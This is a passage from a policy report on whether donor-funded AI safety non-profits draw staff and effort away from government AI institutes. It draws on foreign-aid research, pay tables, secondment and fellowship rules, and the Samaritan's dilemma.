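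The journal version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), has a more conditional abstract, in which the NGO hires away government staff where skilled people are scarce. Where they are relatively abundant, the NGO hires a second person, who complements the government's service. The abstract omits infant mortality and schools, which are both in the working paper's abstract. The loss of government staff and services is central to both versions and has the firmest experimental support.

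Uganda's government was also unusually bad at replacing people. Local health centres were supposed to replace volunteers who left, but most had too few staff to keep track of who had gone. A government that noticed its losses and could recruit again would suffer less if the same number of people were hired away.

### Pay gaps in aid work

In many countries that receive aid, NGOs and the United Nations pay more than the government. Deserranno and colleagues collected examples from earlier research. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a financial assistant earned $87 a month in government and $583 at an American NGO. In Afghanistan, a driver earned $40 from the government, $500 from a large international NGO and more than $800 from the UN. NGOs in Mozambique paid health workers five to twenty times what the public sector did. The UN paid about twice the government rate for similar work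 in Timor-Leste, three times in Kosovo and Haiti, and forty times in the Congo.

Ashraf Ghani, later Afghanistan's president, said that within six months of becoming finance minister, "my best people had been stolen by international aid organizations". In a code of conduct published in 2008, Pfeiffer and colleagues asked health NGOs to limit hiring from public health systems, limit the pay gap between the sectors, and plan jointly with the government.

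A government can lose officials' time even if they don't resign. PDRI-DevLab (2026), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports newer evidence from Uganda on officials who receive allowances for working on donor projects. Higher allowances led them to put more effort into the projects and fewer hours into their regular government work, a change that would not show up in a count of ministry staff.

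### What AI experts earn

The British government has already loosened its pay rules to compete for AI safety experts. *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job notice that closed on 30 September 2026, lists a base salary of £74,605 for a researcher at the top level, plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395 that nearly doubles it. In an earlier notice, *Research Director*, the institute offered to consider paying more than the usual maximum of £145,000 for that post.

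In September, Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, published its pay scale in *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. The dollar figures for AISI below assume $1.30 to the pound.

| Level | AISI, London | AISI in dollars | Resolution, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | $85,000–98,000 | $236,000 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | $111,000–124,000 | $346,000 |
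| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | $137,000–150,000 | $451,000 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | $163,000–176,000 | $670,000 |
| 7 | £145,000 | $189,000 | $930,000 |

The two employers may define the same level differently, and Berkeley is expensive to live and hire in. AISI also pays into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at the top of its pay range. Even so, AISI's highest listed package is worth less than Resolution's lowest salary. If the levels did match, Resolution would be paying roughly two and a half to five times as much, which is towards the lower end of the pay gaps found in aid work.

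However, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Resolution's pay as well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, so Resolution's pay scale is a poor guide to what METR or Redwood pays. It also says that Resolution won't match the equity, or company shares, that employees receive at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's employees may put $60 billion into charitable accounts gives some idea of what that equity can be worth.

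Pay is only one of the obstacles governments face in hiring AI experts. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules and slow security clearance, which can keep recent arrivals in Britain out of classified discussions. Name-blind recruitment, meant to be fair, can also make it harder to spot someone with a rare skill. In the United States, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, blames pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules. Divestment rules can force new officials to sell shares that conflict with their duties, which is an unusually large sacrifice for someone coming from a frontier lab.

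Some of these rules can change. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AISI asked in 2024 for help in hiring people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission, which enforces open competition for British civil service jobs, let AISI appoint some specialists without open competition if they passed several technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the number AISI could hire this way and extended the method to other public bodies. Competition for staff had pushed the government to improve its recruitment, a small part of state capacity. But the Commission describes such exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so they do less to build a permanent staff.

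### Who has moved where

Berger said that the public institutes struggle to keep staff, but he gave no numbers. The moves of individual researchers are a rough substitute, though they over-represent famous people and can't be used to calculate a turnover rate.

The clearest case of people leaving government for a donor-funded organisation is Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders included Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of AISI's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The others came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. In its launch announcement, Sequent said more researchers from the Alignment Team would join and it hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

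Donors who fund alignment research usually have no government team to displace, but here a government had built one, and Resolution, a donor-funded organisation, hired its leading scientist. Resolution also has a reason to keep recruiting, because $52 million of its $160 million grant depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. This incentive is close to the opposite of the aid code's guidance.

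It is less clear whether the grant caused the departures. The founders announced their plans while they were still hoping to raise $100–150 million, and Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. They may have decided to leave before looking for money, or they may have been willing to leave only because they knew donors had plenty of it. They said they wanted a new organisation that would put researchers with different approaches in one building and have enough money to automate much of the work. They did not give pay as a reason.

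People have also moved into government. Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI, his first government job. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he thought coordination was important and under-resourced. According to the red-team notice, AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. So AISI has attracted people from employers that could pay them far more.

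The American centre has a similar record but has had more political trouble. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, which Coefficient largely funds, identifies Paul Christiano as the centre's head of AI safety. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. In April, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns became the centre's leader, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

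AISI's senior managers have mostly come from inside government. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the technology ministry in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his temporary successor had worked in government since 2007. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became director in August 2026. The research side looks more exposed, as the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, who was its research director, as former staff.

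### Would these people have worked for a lab instead?

AI companies are the largest bidders for these researchers, which gives donors their best defence against the charge that they displace government capacity. Someone who takes a job at METR may have turned down a company, in which case METR's donors have kept a skilled person in public-interest work without taking one from any government.

Suppose a non-profit hires 60 people. Without it, 35 of them would work at frontier labs, 15 at universities and 10 at a government institute. The non-profit therefore leaves the institute with 10 fewer people, but 35 more people work outside the labs. The loss could still be serious for the institute if all 10 belonged to the same small team.

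The NGO hired away government health workers in about one Ugandan village in two, but that rate is probably too high for AI. The government and the NGO were the only providers of modern medicine in those villages, so an experienced health worker had nowhere else to use her skills, while an AI researcher who leaves government has many possible employers.

Sequent's announcement partly supports the donors' defence, because the founders treat joining a lab as the natural alternative and give reasons for refusing. They thought they might need to "yell" if alignment turned out to be very hard, which is easier from outside a company. They also believed that safety research inside the labs had narrowed to too few approaches. A lab may well have been the realistic alternative for recruits from Timaeus or a university. But the immediate alternative for Irving and his colleagues was to stay in their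 government jobs. Irving had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, though, so he could presumably have gone back to a company at any time.

The defence is also weaker for people who joined AISI from a frontier lab, because they have already shown that a lab salary won't necessarily keep them there. These are the people a government has the best chance of hiring, but a non-profit can offer them much of what drew them to government, including a public purpose, along with higher pay and fewer rules. A well-funded non-profit may therefore compete with AISI for them more effectively than a company that pays twice as much. Irving's career fits this pattern, but his case alone doesn't establish how common it is.

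Scarcity matters here as it did in Uganda, and it is worst among senior researchers. Sequent conceded that the field is short of experienced people to found new teams and that its own recruitment might worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so at first it will employ experienced researchers while training few new ones. Other non-profits are also growing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces 2025 commitments, mostly from donors, that will help FAR.AI expand its technical team. Junior posts are probably easier to fill, since training programmes like MATS keep adding newcomers.

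In the United States, the government's own hiring is the tighter limit. CAISSI's careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, from cybersecurity to industry partnerships, all marked as not hiring. Before its latest name change, CAISSI invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers. While the centre has no vacancies, non-profits can't be taking recruits from it. They can still hire away its existing staff, and each departure does more damage while the centre isn't hiring.

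These problems make the aid code hard to copy directly. If donors forbade their grantees to hire from AISI, a researcher determined to leave could still join a company. AISI would then lose the researcher anyway, and the non-profits would miss out on a colleague. The rule would help only with people who would have stayed at AISI without an offer from a non-profit, and nobody knows what share of leavers they are.

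### Donor-funded staff as future regulators

Berger answers that the flow will eventually reverse and regulators will hire the people donors have trained. Christiano's career shows that this can happen. He brought years of relevant experience to the government when he moved from a non-profit he had founded to a senior post in the American centre. But he had been a leading researcher at OpenAI before founding the non-profit, so a government might have been able to hire him without his years there.

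The effect on government capacity depends a good deal on timing. Suppose a non-profit hires 100 people, 10 of whom would otherwise have worked for the government throughout. Four years later, 15 of the others join a new regulator that could not have hired them without their training. By then the government has lost 40 person-years of work. It now has 5 more people than it would have had, so it takes another eight years to make up the loss. If the original 10 also return, the government has 15 more people and recovers in under three years.

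A twelve-year delay would defeat Berger's purpose if the dangerous period comes sooner. But if the government would have hired none of the 100 in the early years, every later recruit is a gain. Berger's argument is therefore strongest where the government starts with almost no demand for these skills and then wants many people quickly, and weakest where a capable public team already exists and loses members to a better-funded employer.

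A regulator must also have jobs to offer and be able to hire the people in the pool. CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many researchers, whereas AISI can take almost any nationality for technical roles. CAISI's funding for 2026 was about $15 million, part of it a loan, according to Transformer, and a House committee bill would raise this only to $20 million. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill would let NIST, CAISI's parent agency, keep its special authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035. This would make hiring easier but would not fund salaries.

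The argument also doesn't account for Burns's removal. The government had found a well-qualified person who was willing to leave industry, then reversed the appointment for political reasons. Training more candidates wouldn't have prevented that. In Washington, at least, a shortage of experts seems to be a smaller obstacle than a lack of money and political support.

Pay could also make it harder for researchers to return to government. A Resolution researcher on $451,000 would have to take a pay cut of roughly two thirds to join AISI at the same nominal level. Irving's move to AISI suggests that some people will accept such cuts, but people take on mortgages and school fees to match their income. If donors keep raising salaries, the pool of possible regulators may grow without any increase in the number who would accept a regulator's salary.

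### Evidence that would settle the argument

To settle the argument, researchers would need an employment history for everyone who joins or leaves the public institutes and the main non-profits, with dates, pay and type of contract. The histories would show how many non-profit staff came from government and how many later joined it. They should distinguish between researchers and managers, who seem to move differently, and between resignations and fixed-term contracts that ended.

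A record of the job offers people turned down would be the most informative evidence. If someone at METR rejected an offer from AISI, the institute lost a recruit. If they rejected one from Anthropic, the donor probably kept them out of a company. Such a record would miss people who never applied to the government because they knew of a better job elsewhere, so a survey should also ask what they would have done without that job. People may answer that question in a way that flatters their present choice, but they are unlikely to misremember a recent written offer.

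Large grants can partly substitute for the lottery in Uganda. Resolution's money went to alignment research, so one could compare resignations and unfilled posts on AISI's alignment side with those on its cybersecurity side, before and after June 2026. The comparison would mislead if the alignment researchers were already unhappy before the grant, and the numbers would be very small. The Civil Service Commission publishes some of the data, listing the senior appointments it exempts from open competition, but these cover arrivals and not departures. AISI must know how long it took to replace the people who left with Irving, and whether their successors came from companies, universities or other parts of government.

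## Outside money inside government: seconded staff, gifts and joint funds

A non-profit that hires an AI expert can still lend her to a government agency and go on paying her. Donors can also give money to an agency directly, or pay into a fund that the agency runs. What the agency has left when the help ends depends a good deal on which route the money took.

### How an American secondment works

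The main American law on secondment is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which Congress passed to strengthen state and local governments. Since 1975, however, federal agencies have mainly used it to bring in people from colleges and universities, according to *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

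The regulations in the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) set conditions for a research non-profit to lend, for example, an engineer to the Commerce Department. The department must first certify that one of the non-profit's main functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments or universities. The engineer must also have spent at least 90 days in a career position at the non-profit, so a donor can't hire someone from a company and send her to the department immediately. The engineer, the non-profit and the department then sign a written agreement.

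If the engineer comes on detail, she remains an employee of the non-profit, which keeps paying her salary and benefits, and the department may reimburse all, some or none of the cost. If she comes by appointment, she becomes a temporary federal employee and the department pays her. The four agencies that GAO examined in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) used only detail assignments.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advises in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that the side that benefits more should pay more of the cost. By that standard, a department that gets a full-time AI expert should usually pay most of her salary. But OPM allows exceptions when an organisation can't afford its share, and the two sides can agree that the department will pay nothing.

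In one well-documented AI case, the government covered the cost of the secondment. Ben Buchanan of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology joined the Biden White House under the Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government repaid it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Senator Ted Cruz and other critics attacked the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

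An assignment can last two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. Either side can end it at any time, preferably with 30 days' notice, and it ends automatically if the engineer stops working for the non-profit. The agreement should give her the right to return to her old job or a similar one. She has no duty to serve the government afterwards, whereas a federal employee who goes the other way, to a university for example, must do so for as long as the assignment lasted.

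OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan to them, because the programme is not meant to help anyone change careers. The regulations don't seem to prevent these people from applying for federal jobs later. But under the law they are normally expected to return to their non-profits, whereas Berger hopes that regulators will hire them.

These time limits apply to people, not posts, so an agency could fill the same post with successive secondees for twenty years without breaking the four-year rule.

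Agencies have used the Act sparingly. GAO found that people on loan made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each of four agencies: the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA. Fewer than 100 arrived at each agency in any year from 2016 to 2020. Officials liked the speed, since they could usually bring in someone they already knew without advertising. Some also liked being able to get skills when they had money now but might not have it later. That is a sensible use of temporary staff, but it also lets an agency put off asking for a permanent budget.

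### Fellowships

Personal offices and committees in Congress, which are not among the agencies listed in the Act's regulations, take outside fellows under House and Senate rules. The fellowship programme usually pays the fellows. Executive agencies can also take fellows through Schedule A(r), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) treats separately from secondment.

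| Route | Legal employer | Who pays the salary | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail under the 1970 Act | Home organisation | Home organisation; the agency may repay some or all | Two years, plus two |
| Appointment under the 1970 Act | Agency | Agency | Two years, plus two |
| Schedule A(r) fellowship | Agency | Agency | Four years |
| Congressional fellowship | Usually the programme or a partner | Programme or its donors | Often one year, sometimes renewable |

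The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest large programme, which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 and later added placements in federal agencies. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since the mid-2010s. In 2021 Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for people interested in AI and biotechnology, with placements in agencies, Congress and think tanks. It paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner.

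Open Philanthropy expected nearly all its fellows to find a host. It pointed out that TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS fellows the year before. Demand was strong, but the offices didn't have to pay the fellows' salaries. An office that wouldn't give up a paid post to hire a technologist still has good reason to accept a free one, so these figures don't show how many technologists Congress would have hired itself.

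The Horizon Institute for Public Service has run a similar programme since 2022. It received $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable, a site that compiles charities' tax filings. The largest sum, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Horizon has given money to TechCongress and AAAS, according to Impala, a similar site, so the three programmes are not entirely separate.

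Horizon funds its fellows for one to two years, at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. In a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, Horizon reports that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is training and placing 35 more in 2026, its largest group so far. At those salaries, 35 fellows would cost roughly $3–7 million a year. That is a large sum compared with CAISI's entire 2026 budget of about $15 million, though Horizon's fellows are spread over many offices and some go to think tanks.

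The reported share of fellows who stay in policy or public service has fallen slightly. Founders Pledge had reported that every fellow who finished stayed, while *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) gives the share as "over 90%", again counting policy and government together. A small decline is to be expected as more people leave the programme. The numbers come from Horizon, which has an interest in them, and even Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, thought it "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers. The fellows it interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Tracking the applicants whom Horizon narrowly rejected would be a better check, because many of them presumably wanted the same careers.

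TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives a less flattering but more useful figure. Of the 130 fellows the organization had placed by December 2025, 35, or about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff, in jobs that Congress pays for. Five made the move in 2025, including one who became a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security Committee and another who joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls and technology standards. The 27% isn't directly comparable with Horizon's 90%, because it leaves out fellows who went to agencies or think tanks. It also isn't clear whether all 35 are still in their posts.

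### After the cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, and the science agencies lost many of the people who might have hired or worked with a technical fellow. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* counts 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, shrank by 15%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). Later data may show a bigger fall, since Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, reported that NASA's loss doubled from 12% to 24% when OPM added the figures for January 2026.

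People on temporary assignment were especially easy to remove. The National Science Foundation has long relied on "rotators", scientists who come for a few years, mostly on loan from universities. According to Ground News' *10,000+ STEM Ph.D.s Exit Federal Agencies in 2025*, the agency eliminated three quarters of these positions in 2025, while its total staff fell by just over 30%. Rotators made up 45% of the scientists with doctorates who left. The Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) puts the agency's net loss at 205 of its 517 scientists with doctorates.

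This case shows what can happen when an agency uses temporary staff to meet a permanent need. It does not involve donors withdrawing, since universities employed most of these rotators. In 2018, GAO recommended that the foundation develop a strategy for using rotators alongside permanent staff and evaluate what the rotators contributed. By May 2021, the foundation had not fully done so.

The government also closed one of its own main routes into the civil service. An executive order ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, which had recruited people with advanced degrees since 1978, and agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows program* (2025). By July 2026 the official tone had changed somewhat. When the U.S. Digital Corps, a government-run fellowship for technologists,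 graduated its largest class, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

The outside programmes survived the cuts. AAAS's list of programme managers for 2026–27 still covers NIST, the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation, although in mid-2025 its fellowship director was looking for private organisations to join a new pilot. TechCongress had hoped to recruit up to 20 fellows for January 2026, half for each party, and placed 15. These figures do not show how many fellows lost a placement early because of the cuts.

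Horizon expanded, and in July 2026 it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could start work on AI security in executive offices almost immediately. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and from $250,000 for senior fellows. According to the notice, Horizon encourages people with previous government experience to apply and prefers those who have held a security clearance.

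Donors may therefore be paying to send back some of the people whom the government let go. That isn't crowding out by itself, because the administration had its own political reasons for cutting staff, and nobody has shown that it counted on donors to replace them. The effect on what agencies do next is harder to judge. An office that gets an experienced AI adviser from Horizon in 2026 may learn how useful the adviser is and ask for a permanent post in its next budget, or it may ask Horizon for another adviser.

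### Gifts to agencies

An American agency needs legal authority to accept a gift and use it, because Congress decides how much agencies may spend. A donor therefore can't simply give an agency money to hire more staff. For a few agencies, Congress has also created a separate charity that raises private money for the agency's work. It authorised the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health in 1990 and the CDC Foundation, which supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in 1992.

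These foundations are outside the government, can accept money from companies and philanthropists, and can hire under their own rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the CDC Foundation hired temporary public health workers and placed them in state and local health departments. This was quick, but the workers were on the foundation's payroll. A department that wanted to keep them had to find positions and funding for them.

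NIST had no such foundation when members of Congress proposed one in 2024. A foundation could pay for computing time, visiting researchers or prizes for AI testing that NIST's budget wouldn't cover. It would also make donations very visible to the committees that set the budget. The closest evidence on displacement is Sav's study of gifts to American public colleges, though a university's general budget is easier to replace than a specialised laboratory's. Still, a gift that pays for NIST's ordinary salaries would be more likely to displace public funding than one that pays for equipment NIST would never have bought.

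### The Alignment Project

Britain's AISI has instead used outside money to help pay for research at universities and other organisations, through its Alignment Project. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and now has more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and Amazon Web Services offered computing credits. Public research funders are among the other backers.

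AISI leads the project, with advice from a board of outside experts. This lets a government body direct private money towards research it considers important, whereas an American office that accepts a free fellow gains only an extra member of staff. AISI's staff also practise judging proposals and learn who in the field does good work, both of which are part of state capacity. But the research takes place outside AISI, and the people who learn most from it usually work for other organisations.

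To run the fund, AISI needs staff who can tell a promising alignment proposal from a weak one. Irving and some of his colleagues have left for Resolution, which is funded by donors. Philanthropy is therefore helping to pay for the fund while making it harder for AISI to keep the people best able to run it.

Nobody outside government can tell whether the private contributions raised or lowered the government's own. Ministers may have put in more because outside money made the fund seem better value, or they may have planned a £27 million fund and let others cover part of it. Budget papers from before the first contribution, if they exist, might show which.

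### Project units and salary top-ups in foreign aid

Aid donors have placed money and people inside other countries' governments for decades. They often set up a project implementation unit, an office that manages a donor's project with its own staff, accounts and procedures. The unit may be inside the ministry building, but it reports largely to the donor. It gets the project done and satisfies the donor's auditors, but the ministry's regular staff may learn little from it, and the unit's staff contracts end when the project does.

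By 2005 donors regarded these units as a problem. In the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, they and the governments they supported set a target of cutting the number of parallel units by two thirds by 2010, but they missed it by a wide margin. A donor that must account for its money next year has a strong reason to want its own staff in charge, and AI donors could easily come under the same pressure.

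A salary top-up adds donor money to the pay of an official who stays in her ordinary government job. Malawi tried this on a large scale in the 2000s, when donors helped to fund a 52% pay rise for doctors, nurses and other health workers. The number of workers in the main groups rose by about half in five years. The programme also expanded training, so the top-ups can't explain all of the growth, and the government could not meet the resulting pay bill without donors. Top-ups can also draw officials towards the donor's work, as project allowances did in Uganda.

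American law mostly rules out outside salary top-ups for federal employees. The criminal provisions that OPM lists include a ban on taking a salary from outside the government for government work. Under the 1970 Act, however, an employer can go on paying someone it has lent to an agency. If her duties were created specially for the assignment, her pay can be based on her old job rather than the federal scale. The effect is close to a top-up, but the higher pay is tied to her and does not stay with the agency when she leaves.

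### Rare skills and ordinary posts

Jennifer Pahlka, founder of Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments use technology, distinguished two kinds of secondee in 2026. Some have rare skills that an agency needs for a limited time, while others fill posts that the agency should be able to fill itself. The same law covers both, and an agency may be equally pleased with either, but the second kind can hide a broken hiring system and, in Pahlka's view, reduce the pressure to repair it.

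GAO's examples of the first kind include a programme manager for AI brought in by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. DARPA officials said his or her work led to major innovations in voice recognition. The US Military Academy borrowed professors to teach subjects such as nuclear engineering. No agency needs to employ a leading specialist in every field for life, and some of these people would never have left a tenured job permanently.

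Some AI safety work is like this. A researcher who has spent years on how models might deceive their overseers could spend a year at CAISI designing a test that nobody there could have designed. Running that test on each new model is routine work for a testing agency, and drafting AI legislation is routine work for a congressional committee that deals with the subject every year. Horizon and TechCongress send people to do both specialised and routine policy work, so Pahlka's distinction has to be applied to each post, not to a whole programme.

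The clearest sign that a post has outlasted its donor's funding is a line in the public budget. Retention figures can be high even when no such line exists. Suppose an agency hosts three fellows in a row, for two years each, and all three later find jobs elsewhere in government. The programme can report that 100% of them stayed in public service, which may be good for the government as a whole, but after six years the agency still has no AI post of its own. TechCongress's 35 staffers are better evidence, because a congressional office has a limited budget and has to give up something else to pay for a staffer. It would be better still to know whether the office hired another technologist when the first one left.

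A second thing to look for is whether government changes its hiring rules, as it did when AISI got permission to appoint some specialists without open competition. In the United States, the pay scale for most federal professionals stops just short of $200,000, while Horizon's senior fellows start at $250,000. To keep such a fellow's post going, an agency would need special pay authority or a candidate willing to take a pay cut. If fellows arrive year after year at salaries the agency can't match and nobody tries to change the rules, the fellowship is probably substituting for ordinary hiring.

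It is harder to observe whether the knowledge stays after a secondee leaves. A year later, the agency could ask its permanent staff to repeat her test on a new model and explain the result. If they can't, the agency had her skill only while she was there. OPM's list of required contents for each agreement includes how the secondee will use what she learned after the assignment, but not what her colleagues should be able to do by then. Adding that item would cost almost nothing, and a donor could make it a condition of funding.

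GAO found that OPM doesn't know how often agencies use the 1970 Act because its data are incomplete. GAO recommended that OPM collect better data, but OPM disagreed. Horizon and the other programmes could fill part of the gap by publishing, for every placement, the office, the dates, who paid and whether the office later created a permanent post. The Rapid Response fellows would be a good group to start with, since Horizon recruited them to relieve a shortage of government experts. If their host offices still depend on donor-funded fellows when these placements end, the shortage will have persisted.

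## Whether outside provision weakens the pressure to build public institutions

An office that keeps receiving fellows it doesn't have to pay for has little reason to ask for a permanent post, and outside provision can similarly weaken demand for new institutions across a whole political system. Governments usually create an institution because somebody demands one. Voters complain, a committee holds hearings after a disaster, or officials tell their minister that they can't do their jobs. If a charity already does the work tolerably well, fewer people complain, and the minister works on other problems.

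Donors could weaken public capacity by reducing the pressure to build it, even if they displace no public money and hire no officials. This effect is hard to observe because it consists of laws and agencies that nobody tries to create. Economists have modelled it, and political scientists have looked for signs of it in countries where donors and NGOs provide many basic services.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

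The problem takes its usual name from the economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which the Independent Review reprinted in 2025. A Samaritan decides whether to help someone in need, and the recipient decides how hard to work. Each cell below lists the Samaritan's payoff and then the recipient's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
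|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan is better off helping whatever the recipient does, since she gets 4 rather than 2, or 3 rather than 1. The recipient knows she will help, so he compares only his payoffs in the top row and works less. If she refused, he would work more, because he would get 2 rather than 1.

The Samaritan could solve her problem by threatening to help only a recipient who works, if she could bind herself to the threat. He would then have to choose between 3 for working and 1 for not working, so he would work, and she would get 4 instead of 3. But if she can't bind herself and he doesn't work, helping him is worth 3 to her and refusing is worth only 1. He expects her to help anyway, so he doesn't work.

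According to ProMarket, Buchanan was at least as worried about the Samaritan as about the recipient, though people often cite his essay as a warning that help harms those who receive it. To change the recipient's behaviour, the Samaritan would have to watch him suffer for a while, and Buchanan thought modern people had become too "soft" to do that. He therefore looked to rules that people adopt in advance, and to agents who must follow fixed instructions.

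In the AI version, the Samaritan is a donor who pays for model testing, and the recipient is a government that could build a testing agency. Refusing to help would mean leaving dangerous models untested, perhaps for years, in the hope that the government notices. A donor who believes the danger lies in the next few years would find it almost impossible to carry out a threat to withhold funding.

Buchanan also described a passive version of the game, in which the Samaritan would rather not help someone who is already working. Donors who look for neglected problems, as Berger does, are closer to this Samaritan. Sescon shows in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* that the passive game has two stable outcomes. Either the recipient does the work and the Samaritan stays away, or the Samaritan helps and the recipient does less. If one side can commit first, it can determine the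 outcome. A donor who opens a large laboratory while a government is still deciding what to do may therefore unintentionally lead the government to do less.

#### Two objections to the model

*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that a Samaritan whose altruism passes a certain threshold faces no dilemma, because no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the table, any move away from the cell with payoffs of 3 and 4 would leave the recipient worse off. A donor who only wants somebody to test the models may likewise be content, and so may the government. But the table leaves out the citizens who will need a public agency if the donor loses interest.

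Sescon himself objects that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's effort. He imagines a farmer who works four hours a day and is still short of food. If food aid more than covers the shortfall, the farmer may cut back to two hours. But if the farmer has spare land and receives a tractor and training, it may become best to work eight hours. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances were generally associated with less work, but with more work among people who already worked long hours.

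In the budget model, the effect also depended on how easily one kind of spending could replace the other. In politics, it depends on whether ministers and legislators believe that the donor's work can replace the government's. A charity that runs tests lacks a regulator's legal powers, but a busy legislator may not notice the difference.

### Why aid donors rarely carry out their threats

Svensson (1997), in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, applied the idea to foreign aid. In his model, donors give more where people are poorer. Governments know this, so they have less incentive to make costly reforms that would reduce poverty and, with it, their aid. Donors can attach conditions, but these work only if donors can commit to paying more when things go well than when they go badly. Without that commitment, donors keep responding to need and recipients keep making little effort. Svensson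 described his statistical support for this as preliminary.

He also suggested that donors might do better by giving part of their budget to an agency that is less concerned about poverty than they are. The agency would find it easier to withhold aid, and everyone might eventually benefit, including the poor.

Donors who fund whatever government neglects can also weaken its incentive to build its own capacity. Suppose donors want a country to have 20 units of AI testing and will pay for whatever the government doesn't provide. If the government provides nothing, donors buy all 20. If it builds an agency that provides 10, donors buy the other 10 and spend the money they save abroad. The country has 20 units either way, so the government has paid for an agency without gaining any extra testing. It might still want the agency for its legal powers or in case donors leave, but those benefits are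 less immediate than the cost.

Donors may also undermine one another's conditions. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list competition among donors as one of four main constraints on making aid more effective, along with fungibility, weak threats of sanctions and the cost of monitoring. AI safety has several large funders, and a government that ignored one funder's demands could still benefit from a laboratory that another paid for. Most AI safety donors also have no aid to withhold from governments, because they fund non-profits. The closest they could come to setting a condition would be to publish an end date for a service that a government could run itself, and they would have to be willing to let the service lapse.

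### Pahlka on workarounds

Jennifer Pahlka argued in 2026 that, in rich countries, useful workarounds can prolong a failing system. Suppose outside technologists rescue a benefits website in six weeks. Claimants get their money, but the agency avoids the embarrassment that might have made it change how it hires people and buys software, so its next website will probably fail in the same way.

Pahlka's criticism extended to organisations she had founded, but she still thought this kind of work deserved more money. She was not arguing that donors should withdraw. Her criticism and her support for more funding are consistent if the help is worth having now and somebody also works on the cause of the failure.

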